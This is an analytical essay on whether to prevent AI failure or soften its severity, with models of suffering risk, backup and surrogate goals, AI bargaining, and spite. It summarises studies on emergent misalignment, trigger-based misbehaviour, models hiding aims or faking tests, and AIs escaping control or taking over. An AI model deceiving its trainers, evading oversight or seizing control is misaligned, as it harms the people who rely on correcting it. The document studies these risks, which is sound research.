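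The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to favour ending all life, since that would end all suffering. According to an abstract of Knutsson's reply, the objection applies equally to traditional utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian might have to approve of killing everyone if enough happier beings replaced them. Knutsson and Vinding add that believing an outcome is best doesn't by itself permit anyone to bring it about, and that many suffering-focused views include rights against being killed. Those rights would rule out violence, but they would not require a funder to support prevention.

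### Views that give no value to creating happy beings

A person can also reach a downside-focused view without giving suffering extra weight. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that people favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Many philosophers who find this attractive still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. Such views are often called person-affecting, because they judge an outcome by whether it is better or worse for particular people.

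Nearly all of V comes from people who don't exist yet. Suppose a view gives no weight to their happiness, and people already alive account for 1 of V's 100 units. The break-even weight then falls from 50 to 0.5, and softening is 1.5 times as good as prevention even with equal weights. But if the view also ignores future beings who suffer, and S shrinks by the same factor of 100, prevention is again 34 times as good as softening at equal weights. Gloor also notes that if technology could give people alive today extremely long and happy lives, their share of V might be large enough to make the view upside-focused.

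The main difficulty with neutrality is consistency. If adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and adding the same person with a much better life does too, then the two resulting worlds should be equally good. But the second world is better for that person and worse for nobody.

*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* defends treating happiness and misery differently, arguing that suffering is a problem but the absence of pleasure is not when nobody exists to be deprived of it. Knutsson goes further and holds that there is no positive welfare, only lives with more or fewer flaws. In the model, this view sets V to zero.

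Most survey participants don't seem to share these views. In two experiments with 157 and 369 people, Caviola and colleagues found participants thought adding a happy person improved a world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of participants thought a possible child's future suffering, but not its future happiness, was morally relevant to a couple's choice. But in a pilot with 101 people, participants rated pushing a button to create a happy person 4.4 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 was extremely good, and rated creating an unhappy person 1.4, close to the worst possible rating.

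## What can change the severity of an AI failure

Every calculation so far has assumed a value for softening's rate, r_S, usually 3%. The true rate could be zero. It depends on what would cause the suffering in a failed future, and on whether anything people do before losing control could still affect those causes afterward.

### Where the suffering would come from

An AI with no interest in suffering might cause it as a by-product of other work. Powerful AI systems might threaten or fight each other. An AI might also have goals that include hurting others. Most proposed measures address only one of these sources, so the percentage cut in S equals the percentage cut in that source times the source's share of S. The table uses assumed shares for the running example and shows how much a unit of effort would have to achieve.

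| Source of suffering | Assumed share of S | Cut in the source that lowers S by 1% | Cut in the source that lowers S by 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of an indifferent AI's work | 60% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Threats and conflict | 30% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Cruelty or spite | 10% | 10% | 30% |

A measure also works only if developers adopt it, its effect lasts through the rest of training, and the AI keeps it after taking control. Suppose a measure would end all suffering from threats and conflict if it lasted, but developers would adopt it in half of the failures, and it would last in a fifth of those. It would cut S by 30% × 50% × 20%, or 3%. If developing it took ten units of effort, r_S would be about 0.3%, well below prevention's 1%. If nothing that developers do to an AI lasts through a takeover, r_S is zero however well the measure is designed.

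### Suffering as a by-product

An AI expanding through space might run software workers and simulations, and Gloor worries that these could suffer. Evolution has produced many sentient animals, which weakly suggests that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer. Sotala and Gloor add that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. An AI might therefore build workers that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs.

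They also explain why such workers might feel little pleasure. According to one psychological hypothesis, negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build its skills and resources. An AI that wanted to stay in command might find those specific responses useful in its workers, but have no use for workers that gathered their own resources.

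All of this may be wrong. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as some philosophers think, few programs would suffer. Gloor also says it is unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. An AI much better than evolution at engineering might find a painless design that worked just as well.

In these cases the AI doesn't want the suffering minds for their own sake, so the amount of suffering depends on how much of its resources it devotes to supporting work. An AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to keep that share low, because every simulation uses material that could have become paperclips. Gloor contrasts it with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping a single paperclip safe and so has no better use for a galaxy than running simulations to look for remote threats to it. If the protector devoted half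 its resources to such work and the paperclip maker devoted 0.1%, the protector could cause 500 times as much suffering.

Gloor thought that AI trained purely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain reward, might resemble the protector. Such an AI could seize control of its own reward signal and then colonise space just to keep the signal safe. One proposal in the 2016 report was therefore to focus ordinary safety work, such as methods for interrupting an AI, on whichever type of AI would fail worst.

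Preventing the most severe types of failure lowers both the probability of failure (P) and its average severity (S). Suppose that failures from reward-seeking AIs account for 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk and have a severity of 2.5, while all other failures have a severity of 0.5, so the average severity is 1. Preventing a tenth of the reward-seeking failures would lower P by half a percentage point to 19.5% and S to about 0.96, reducing expected disvalue from 0.2 to 0.1875. Preventing half a percentage point of the other failures would reduce it only to 0.1975. Targeting the worst type is five times as effective in this example, but only if researchers can tell in advance which type that is.

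### Backup goals and dummy goals

Gloor's best-known proposal is an AI with two layers of goals. The top layer holds the ambitious goal its makers want. If that layer fails certain safety criteria, the AI switches to a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that is less likely to lead to a terrible result. For example, an AI meant to promote human welfare might switch to shutting down its own factories if its idea of welfare drifted too far from what people say they want.

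For this to work, developers would need a way to give an AI layered goals, but today they shape a language model's behaviour through training and cannot simply write a goal into it. People with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria. The AI would also have to switch goals whenever the top goal failed, and only then, but the fault that corrupted the top goal might also disable the switch. Gloor recognises the difficulties with the criteria and the switch but offers no design or test.

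The choice of backup goal could even make r_S negative. Sotala and Gloor warn against using reducing suffering as the backup goal if several powerful AIs exist, because a rival could create large numbers of suffering minds to force the AI with that goal to give way. They mention buying time for people to work on alignment more carefully as another possible objective.

Dummy goals are meant for researchers who don't expect their experimental system to become dangerous and so see no need for elaborate precautions. Gloor suggests that they test such systems with a goal that is easy to program, gives the system interesting problems to solve, and would lead to a decent outcome if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Researchers are more likely to adopt this precaution because it takes little effort, but nobody has shown which goals would lead to a decent outcome. An AI might behave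 like the paperclip protector even after achieving a small, easily satisfied goal, which seems the natural candidate for either a dummy or a backup goal.

Another proposal, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to avoid giving the AI a complete description of human values. Sotala and Gloor explain that a reversed sign would be enough to make an AI with such a description maximise the opposite of those values. An AI that had never held the description couldn't work out which futures people would consider worse than death, so this error could not lead it to create them. It would also be harder for other AIs to extort. The drawback is that developers would have to give up, at least at first, on building an AI that understands and pursues everything people value.

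### Threats between AI systems

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how two AIs could end up in a conflict that neither wants. Each AI binds a successor to demand 60% of some resource, hoping the other will settle for 40%. Each learns of the other's commitment too late. Because the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down, they fight.

A war between AIs need not involve much suffering if machines do the fighting. Threats could cause far more, because an AI might create suffering minds to pressure an opponent. This works only if the opponent cares about suffering, so threats matter most when a misaligned AI faces an AI that shares some human values. Their share of S could be close to zero if a single AI takes over quickly and never meets a rival.

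The main proposal for making threats less harmful is a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Bob lets an AI run his business, and a competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless the AI withdraws from the local market. Bob could have given the AI a surrogate goal in advance, making it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed, but if the AI refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

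Alice has to believe the AI really has this goal. She also needs a reason to switch, because she is indifferent between the two threats if the AI responds to both in exactly the same way. Bob could give her one by making the AI slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, the AI could then refuse when giving in would have been better for Bob.

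Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a formal definition. If p stands for the parties' original strategies, f(p) for the changed strategies and U for the parties' payoffs, then f is a safe Pareto improvement when

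U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p

and at least one party does strictly better for some p. The inequality applies to each party separately.

Agreeing to simulate a war instead of fighting one can also make an AI failure less severe. Two AIs bargain as they normally would, but agree that if the talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result. They don't have to agree on what a fair division would be. Suppose they are competing for territory worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 40 units in a real war. On average, each AI would end up with 10 units after a real war and 50 after a simulated one. If talks fail one time in ten, the agreement raises each AI's expected value by 4 units.

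The gain could disappear if making conflict less harmful encouraged the AIs to make bigger demands, just as insurance can make people careless. An AI might therefore join only if the other side promised not to demand more than it would have without the agreement. The 2024 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each party would choose to use the same safe Pareto improvement, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The proof assumes that the parties commit at the same time, can check how the others would have acted in different circumstances, and do not expect those who refuse to join to bargain harder against those who do. DiGiovanni's agenda treats all of these assumptions as open problems, and nobody yet knows whether real AIs would meet them.

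DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs would probably also discover such agreements without human help. If so, conflict already accounts for less of S, and this work can reduce S by less. The remaining danger is that someone rules out the option too early. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. Making an exception for that case would have little downside.

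The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for similar mistakes in current models. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how researchers could test whether models recommend commitments that would block safe Pareto improvements. In DiGiovanni's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

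### Surrogate goals in language models

Surrogate goals are closer to practical use than backup goals. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

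The researchers asked each model 20 times per scenario whether to give in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model had given in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that never mentioned surrogate goals;
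- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did far worse. The team also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model with a well-made surrogate goal should act normally in these scenarios. It should not, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they did not.

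These results show that developers can produce the intended behaviour in simple cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. The three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite many of the threats. No threatener took part, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would switch to the harmless threat.

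The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, but it may also be the easiest method to lose in an AI failure. It depends on separate software that passes messages between conversations, and an AI that had escaped control could stop using that software. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effects seem more likely to last, but it also changed behaviour more when there was no threat.

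### Spite in an AI's goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. A spiteful AI might create suffering because it valued the suffering. It would also be more willing to fight, because it would mind the damage less and enjoy its opponent's losses.

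AIs can become spiteful without anyone intending it. If developers train AIs in contests and keep only the highest scorer, an AI benefits as much from harming a rival as from improving its own score. A reputation for spite can also help an AI, because opponents give in to someone who will accept losses to hurt them. An AI that imitates people may copy their desire for revenge. Training can also fail to correct extreme punishments. If several AIs learn to cooperate because any cheat would face endless retaliation, none of them cheats, so the retaliation never happens during training and they never learn that it is too harsh.

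The proposed remedies for spite are ordinary changes to training. Developers could score AIs on their own results rather than their rank, replace some contests with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm, remove examples of vengeful behaviour from the data, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalise it. These steps could be cheap, which would make developers more likely to adopt them. But an AI sometimes needs to punish others to deter cheating, so developers would also need to distinguish reasonable punishment from spite.

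The harder problem is whether efforts to reduce spite would affect an AI that ended up misaligned anyway. In one account of training, an AI first picks up a loose set of motives, and some of these later harden into lasting goals. Removing spite would then work only if developers could predict which early motives a training method produces and how those motives shape the final goals. In another account, the result depends little on the path of training and mostly on what the training rewards and which solutions the model finds easiest to learn. Developers could then choose a reward that encourages less spiteful behavior, but this would fail if the model pretended to pursue that reward while hiding other aims. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that reducing spite in misaligned AIs is possible, though it found nothing in alignment research that strongly ruled it out.

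The work could also backfire. If an AI that shared human values seemed less spiteful, misaligned rivals might offer it worse deals. The centre expects this effect to be small and considers the work "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". This only weakly supports a 3% rate. If a unit of effort had a 60% chance of lowering S by 3% and a 40% chance of raising it by 2%, it would lower S by an expected 1%, the same percentage by which prevention lowers P.

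### Hostility from narrow training

Experiments suggest that AI models can become hostile by accident. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the examples did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected, but it also gave hostile answers in conversations unrelated to programming. It produced statements that AIs should enslave humans and gave violent advice to users with harmless questions.

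The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers, who first reported the result in 2025, call it emergent misalignment. Niels Warncke, a co-author of the paper, is affiliated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which lists the paper in its *Research Agenda* on preventing malevolent AI.

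The results from the comparison models are the most relevant to softening AI failure. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the intent behind the examples as well as their content. A developer who must train on harmful material could avoid much of the hostility by adding an honest explanation of why someone wanted it. This is the clearest evidence so far that a simple change to training can affect how hostile a model becomes.

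Other narrow training had similar effects. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained another GPT-4o on only those lists. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The second model also gave misaligned answers, mainly when the format of the question resembled the lists. In another experiment, models misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

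The experiments show how a spiteful character might begin, but these models are far from being a cruel AI in control of the world. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal. One answer praising the enslavement of humans doesn't show that a model would plan to enslave them, or that it would protect its hostility from later training, so the spiteful character might not last.

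### Whether severity can change separately

Softening is a distinct kind of work only if an AI can be misaligned without being hostile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on this. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They scored each behaviour from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning it became as common as possible. For instance, if a model's rate of abusive answers rose from 20% to 60%, it would score 0.5, because that is half the possible rise from 20% to 100%.

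The models' scores differed greatly, with no clear relation to size. The average across behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. On hostility to humans, Ministral scored 0.46 and Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.07. Something about a model or its earlier training evidently affects how hostile it becomes after the same harmful fine-tuning, but the study could not identify what. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may have inflated its score, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of Qwen3.8-27B to change its behaviour. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

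Domingues and colleagues also compared their scores with the single misalignment rate that most earlier studies reported. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The largest differences were mostly in deception. The single rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for hostility to humans and 76% for abusive content. Because hostility, the trait closest to spite, tended to rise and fall with misalignment as a whole, these results give only limited support for treating severity as separate from the chance of misalignment.

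*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites related research in which different kinds of narrow training led models towards one shared internal representation of misalignment. If hostility and misalignment share a cause inside the model, work against that cause would reduce both, and a developer would have little reason to work on softening separately. However, these experiments all used training that makes models worse in general. None tried to produce a model that resists human control without being hostile, which would be the most direct test of whether r_S is above zero for this source.

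### Preferred traits in a misaligned AI

In Forethought's 2024 list of backup plans, Lukas Finnveden suggests two desirable traits for an AI besides a lack of spite. One is some concern for humans getting what they want. The other is getting less and less benefit from each additional unit of resources, which would give the AI less to gain from a fight and more reason to compromise. Finnveden also thinks an AI with a sense of justice might treat people better if they had shown concern for AI welfare.

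Even a slight concern for humans could lead an AI to spare them, since doing so would take so little of its resources. Finnveden expects that it could also use few resources to monitor people and stop them from competing with it, without making them much less happy. An AI might still not spare humans if it cared intensely about what happened on Earth in the next few years, because their survival would then interfere with its goals.

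The preference for AIs with diminishing returns conflicts with Gloor's warning about paperclip protectors. An AI that gains little from extra resources is easier to bargain with, but if it takes over anyway, it has more to spare for simulations that might suffer. Gloor also noted that protectors may be easier to compromise with. Which effect is larger depends on whether conflict or by-products account for more of S, so this measure could raise or lower S.

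Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that an AI might accept payment for cooperating with humans if it strongly prefers a small, certain gain to a gamble on a huge one. The payments would be too small to help it take over, and people could build a record of paying them reliably. This would mainly prevent failure, since an AI that takes the payment doesn't attempt a takeover. If the AI's caution comes from diminishing returns and it still gains control, Gloor's warning also applies to it.

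Finnveden's favourite project is the research on how training shapes a model's personality, which could help developers choose better training. Fine-tuning might fix a model's behaviour only in situations developers can test, and they can't convincingly stage one in which humans have lost control. As a last resort, Finnveden suggests training several models in different ways and deploying the one with the best traits, but calls this a "hail-mary effort" because the models might realise what the tests were for and fake their answers. Finnveden thinks the chance to influence many traits makes the research perhaps three times as exciting, not a hundred times. Much of its appeal would remain even if it led only to models that accept correction.

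### How likely the worst outcomes are

Published estimates are of little help in setting S. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, but give no figure. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* concludes that nobody can calculate the probability precisely, but that it is too high to ignore.

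The centre's main argument is that astronomical suffering could come about in many ways, and avoiding it means avoiding all of them. Ten independent routes with a 0.5% chance each would give a total of almost 5%. The total is higher than any single probability, but it could still be tiny. Ten routes at one in a million each would give about one in 100,000. Some of the centre's examples, such as factory farming on a cosmic scale, also don't require AI to fail, so they belong in R, the suffering expected when humans keep control.

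Estimates of human survival don't determine S either. The Redwood Research author guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people, but that guess doesn't cover how the survivors would live or what would happen to digital minds.

### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

A sceptic can accept all these routes to suffering and still doubt that anyone can influence them. People working on prevention have to foresee whether an AI will take control, but those trying to make a failure less severe also have to foresee what the AI would do afterwards, perhaps for millions of years, in a world unlike any people have known. Research on forecasting offers little evidence that anyone can make such predictions.

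The main reply is that agents tend to keep their goals. A beginner who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still safely predict that the champion will try to win. Similarly, people may not need to know which stars an AI will reach or what it will build there, as long as they can influence what it wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on spite because it expects an AI to protect its preferences, which would make them last longer than its other habits.

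This reply works best for cruelty, because an AI that takes over without any wish to hurt others has no obvious reason to acquire one later. It works less well for suffering as a by-product, which depends on the AI's methods rather than its ultimate goals. We could know that an AI will always want paperclips without knowing whether its best factory software can feel pain. To reduce that suffering predictably, developers would have to give the AI at least a slight lasting aversion to causing it. In the running example, by-products account for 60% of S and cruelty for only 10%, so success would achieve least against cruelty, the source people could influence most predictably.

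## When prevention and fail-safe measures affect each other

So far, P and S have varied separately. But a fail-safe measure matters only in worlds where alignment has already failed, and those worlds are not typical. A developer who failed to align an AI because they were rushing may have skipped the fail-safe too. If nobody understood how training shapes an AI's goals, the backup goal may be as faulty as the main one.

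### Shared causes

The shared-failure fraction, c, is the fraction of AI failures whose cause also disables the fail-safe measure. If those failures are as severe as the others, softening's rate falls from r_S to

r_S × (1 − c)

In the running example, a c of 0.5 halves the rate from 3% to 1.5%. The suffering weight at which softening becomes better than prevention then rises from 50 to 200.

| Shared-failure fraction (c) | Softening's rate | Break-even weight (w) |
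|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 50 |
| 0.25 | 2.25% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 500 |
| 2/3 | 1% | None |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | None |

When c reaches two-thirds, making failure less severe reduces expected suffering no faster than prevention does. Prevention also makes the good future more likely, so it is better at every finite weight on suffering.

The discount applies only if the original 3% estimate ignored shared causes. If a funder reached 3% by estimating how often developers would install the measure in the projects that fail, the estimate already accounts for those causes.

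Counting failures without weighting them by severity can also mislead. Suppose half of all failures have a shared cause, and that these failures are three times as severe as the rest because careless developers also leave more spite in their models. They then account for three-quarters of the harm. The fail-safe can affect only the remaining quarter, so its rate is 0.75%, not the 1.5% that a simple count would give.

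### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers face the same problem when they build machines with backups. Suppose a power station has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But a single flood could stop both, and so could a maintenance crew that made the same mistake on each.

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these failures can defeat the purpose of having a backup. The nuclear industry has led research on them since a US reactor safety study in 1975.

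One simple way to estimate the danger is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes it, engineers attribute a share β of a component's failures to common causes and treat the rest as independent. For two identical pumps that each fail with probability q, the chance that both fail is roughly

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If β is 10% and q is 1%, the chance that both pumps fail is about 0.11%, about eleven times the chance for independent pumps. Common causes account for more than 90% of that chance. A third identical pump would hardly help, because a flood that stops the first two would stop it too.

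In the AI model, c corresponds to β, alignment to the first pump, and the fail-safe to the second. Engineers can estimate β from records of past breakdowns, but there are no records of AI takeovers, so c has to be a judgement.

The comparison does suggest how to lower c. A cause can spread from one component to another only if something connects them, such as a common design, location or maintenance crew. A fail-safe would share fewer causes with alignment if a separate team built it by a different method and an outside inspector checked that it was in place. Lowering c from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise softening's rate from 1.5% to 2.25%. With c still at 0.5, the fail-safe would have to be 50% more effective to reach the same rate.

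### Whether a fail-safe needs the same skill as alignment

A sceptic can argue that c must be close to 1. To influence what an AI does after it escapes control, developers have to give it some property that survives the rest of training and the takeover. Alignment requires the same skill, so developers who failed to align the AI must lack that skill and could not make the fail-safe work either. For example, a model that hides its real aims during training could also hide its spite from training meant to remove it.

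Gloor replies that steering away from the worst futures takes less control than reaching a particular good one.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much less control the fail-safe requires than alignment does. Suppose developers' skill at shaping an AI's goals is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and alignment requires at least 20. The probability of failure is then 20%, as in the running example. If the fail-safe also requires a skill of 20, it never works when it is needed, and c is 1. If it requires 10, it works in half of the failures, and if it requires 5, it works in three-quarters of them. Softening can beat prevention only if the fail-safe requires less than about 13, or two-thirds of what alignment requires.

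In this example, research that improves everyone's skill helps in two ways. If each developer's skill rose by one point, P would fall from 20% to 19%, and c would fall from 50% to 47% for a fail-safe that requires a skill of 10.

Failure can also have causes other than lack of skill. Gloor's conditions for a very good future include knowing how to give an AI values and having a satisfactory account of what those values are. A team that met only the first condition could still install a backup goal, so c would be low for its failures. A team that could not control its AI's goals at all would probably fail to install either the intended values or the backup goal. A reckless company might have the skill to install a simple fail-safe but not do so. Gloor expects fail-safes to be easiest to introduce where the danger is a near miss, because developers who come close to success are usually aware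 of the risks and open to safety nets.

### Shared causes also lower the value of prevention

The same bad conditions that disable fail-safes can make a rescued future worth less. In Will MacAskill and Phil Trammell's example for Forethought, discussed earlier, the well-run world would achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survived, and the badly run world only 1%.

Because nearly all catastrophes happen in the badly run world, someone who learns that their work averted one should be 95% sure that they live there. Their estimate of the future's value should fall from 10% to

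0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Forethought concludes that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed to be.

In the running example, this is the correction that lowered the upside, V, from 100 to 19. The table shows how it combines with shared causes.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| V = 100 | Break-even w of 50 | Break-even w of 200 |
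| V = 19 | Break-even w of 9.5 | Break-even w of 38 |

With both corrections, the break-even weight is 38, not far from the original 50. Making only one correction would move it a long way up or down, depending on which one. The two corrections do not always nearly cancel. If c is above two-thirds, prevention is better even when the future it saves is worth very little, because prevention also reduces suffering faster.

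### Fail-safes that make failure more likely

A fail-safe could also raise P, because a laboratory that trusts its backup goal might test its AI less thoroughly or release it sooner. If only suffering counts, a 3% cut in severity is still worthwhile as long as P rises by less than about 3% of its value.

The margin is much smaller for people who also value the good future. At equal weights for happiness and suffering, the benefit of the fail-safe disappears if P rises by 0.03% of its value, from 20% to 20.006%. At a weight of 50, it disappears if P rises by 1%, to 20.2%. Someone who weights happiness and suffering equally should therefore support a fail-safe only if it has almost no effect on how carefully developers behave, or if it makes them more careful.

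Economists have studied a similar effect in people and firms that face two risks. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, found that forcing someone to do more about one risk leads them to do less about the other. A law requiring backup goals might likewise draw some effort away from alignment, although their model concerns two separate losses, not two defences against the same loss.

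They also found that when two risks become more closely linked, people spend more on prevention in total but may spend less on preventing one of them. This result depends on people's fear of suffering both losses together. Someone who cared only about the average loss would not change their spending, because the link does not alter the average. With AI failure, however, shared causes matter even to someone who cares only about averages, because those causes determine how often the fail-safe works.

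### Near misses

Better alignment could also make the remaining failures worse. An AI with almost the right values might create vast numbers of minds and get something important about them wrong, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips has no interest in minds except as tools.

Brian Tomasik, whose idea inspired Gloor's report, gives two examples on the website Reducing Suffering. In one, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures live with severe depression or anxiety. In the other, the reversed sign described in the last section makes an AI pursue the opposite of human values. The second future would contain far more suffering because the AI would be trying to cause it. Tomasik calls the reversed sign a toy example and points out that error-correcting memory and independent checks would guard against it.

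Small errors can do more damage than large ones in ordinary life too. In 2016, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received a fake security warning by email, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. An IT worker meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Tomasik observes that a gibberish reply would have been harmless.

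Gloor adds a type of near miss in which the AI cares about minds in the right way but has mistaken basic beliefs or a faulty decision method, which could lead to unforeseen results.

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, which economists use to show that a government would collect no revenue at a tax rate of either 0% or 100%. There would be no near misses without alignment research, because AIs would have goals unrelated to human values, and none with perfect alignment, so the risk peaks somewhere in between.

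In a simple model of the curve's shape, human values have ten parts, the AI must get all ten right, and a near miss means getting exactly nine right.

| Chance of getting each part right | Success | Near miss | Worse than nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 27% | 62% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 0.4% |

In this model, near misses are most common when P, the overall chance of failure, is about 65%. If someone puts P at 20%, further alignment work would make near misses rarer, but if they put it at 95%, the work would make near misses more common until P fell to about 65%. The 65% figure depends on the number of parts, which is invented, but in general the near-miss argument is stronger for people who think alignment is far from succeeding.

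### When better alignment increases expected suffering

Suppose alignment work cuts P by a fraction m and raises the average severity of the remaining failures by a fraction n. Expected disvalue, P × S, rises when

(1 − m)(1 + n) > 1, or n > m / (1 − m)

If the work lowers P by 1%, it increases expected suffering when it also raises S by more than about 1.01%. If it lowers P by 10%, the threshold is about 11%.

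Work that prevented only the mildest failures would raise the average severity of those that remained, but it would still reduce total suffering. A higher average is dangerous when it comes from work that turns mild failures into terrible ones.

To see how many near misses would be too many, suppose the running example's 20% consists of 19 percentage points of ordinary failures, with a severity of 0.5, and one point of near misses, with a severity of 10.5. The average severity is still 1. If alignment work removes one point of ordinary failures, and a tenth of that probability moves to near misses and the rest to success, P falls from 20% to 19.1%, but expected disvalue rises from 0.200 to about 0.206.

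If only suffering counts, the work does harm when more than 4.8% of the failures it changes become near misses. The threshold is higher for people who also value the good futures the work creates.

| Suffering weight (w) | Share of near misses above which the work does harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Only suffering counts | 4.8% |

These limits assume that near misses are 21 times as severe as other failures, but Tomasik is unsure whether they are worse at all. An AI that had absorbed most human values might avoid causing the most extreme pain, while an AI built to make paperclips would have no reason to avoid it in its simulations. In many near misses, the AI might also have such a distorted idea of a mind that it would create few beings able to feel anything. Tomasik has no firm opinion, but thinks cases like the reversed sign could still make near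 misses the greater danger, even if such cases are very unlikely.

The argument also makes the doubtful assumption that, without alignment research, AIs would have goals unrelated to human values. Companies already train their models on human writing and on human judgements of their answers, because customers want products that do roughly what they ask. Near misses may therefore be possible even without further safety research. If so, that research would mostly turn near misses into successes.

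To deal with near misses, Gloor proposes that alignment researchers first solve the problems that could cause the worst ones, so that later progress would be unlikely to create them. For instance, they could compare ways of specifying an AI's values by how bad the result would be if each one failed at its weakest point.

Near misses also strengthen the case for fail-safes. In the example, they make up only 5% of failures but cause 52.5% of the suffering. Suppose a fail-safe works only in near misses, because only careful developers install it. It still applies to more than half of the suffering, so softening's rate is about 1.6%, higher than prevention's 1%. Calculating c from the number of failures would give 95% and understate softening's rate as 0.15%.

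### Keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky argues that developers should avoid any design in which a small error could cause a fate worse than death. A "hyperexistential" risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

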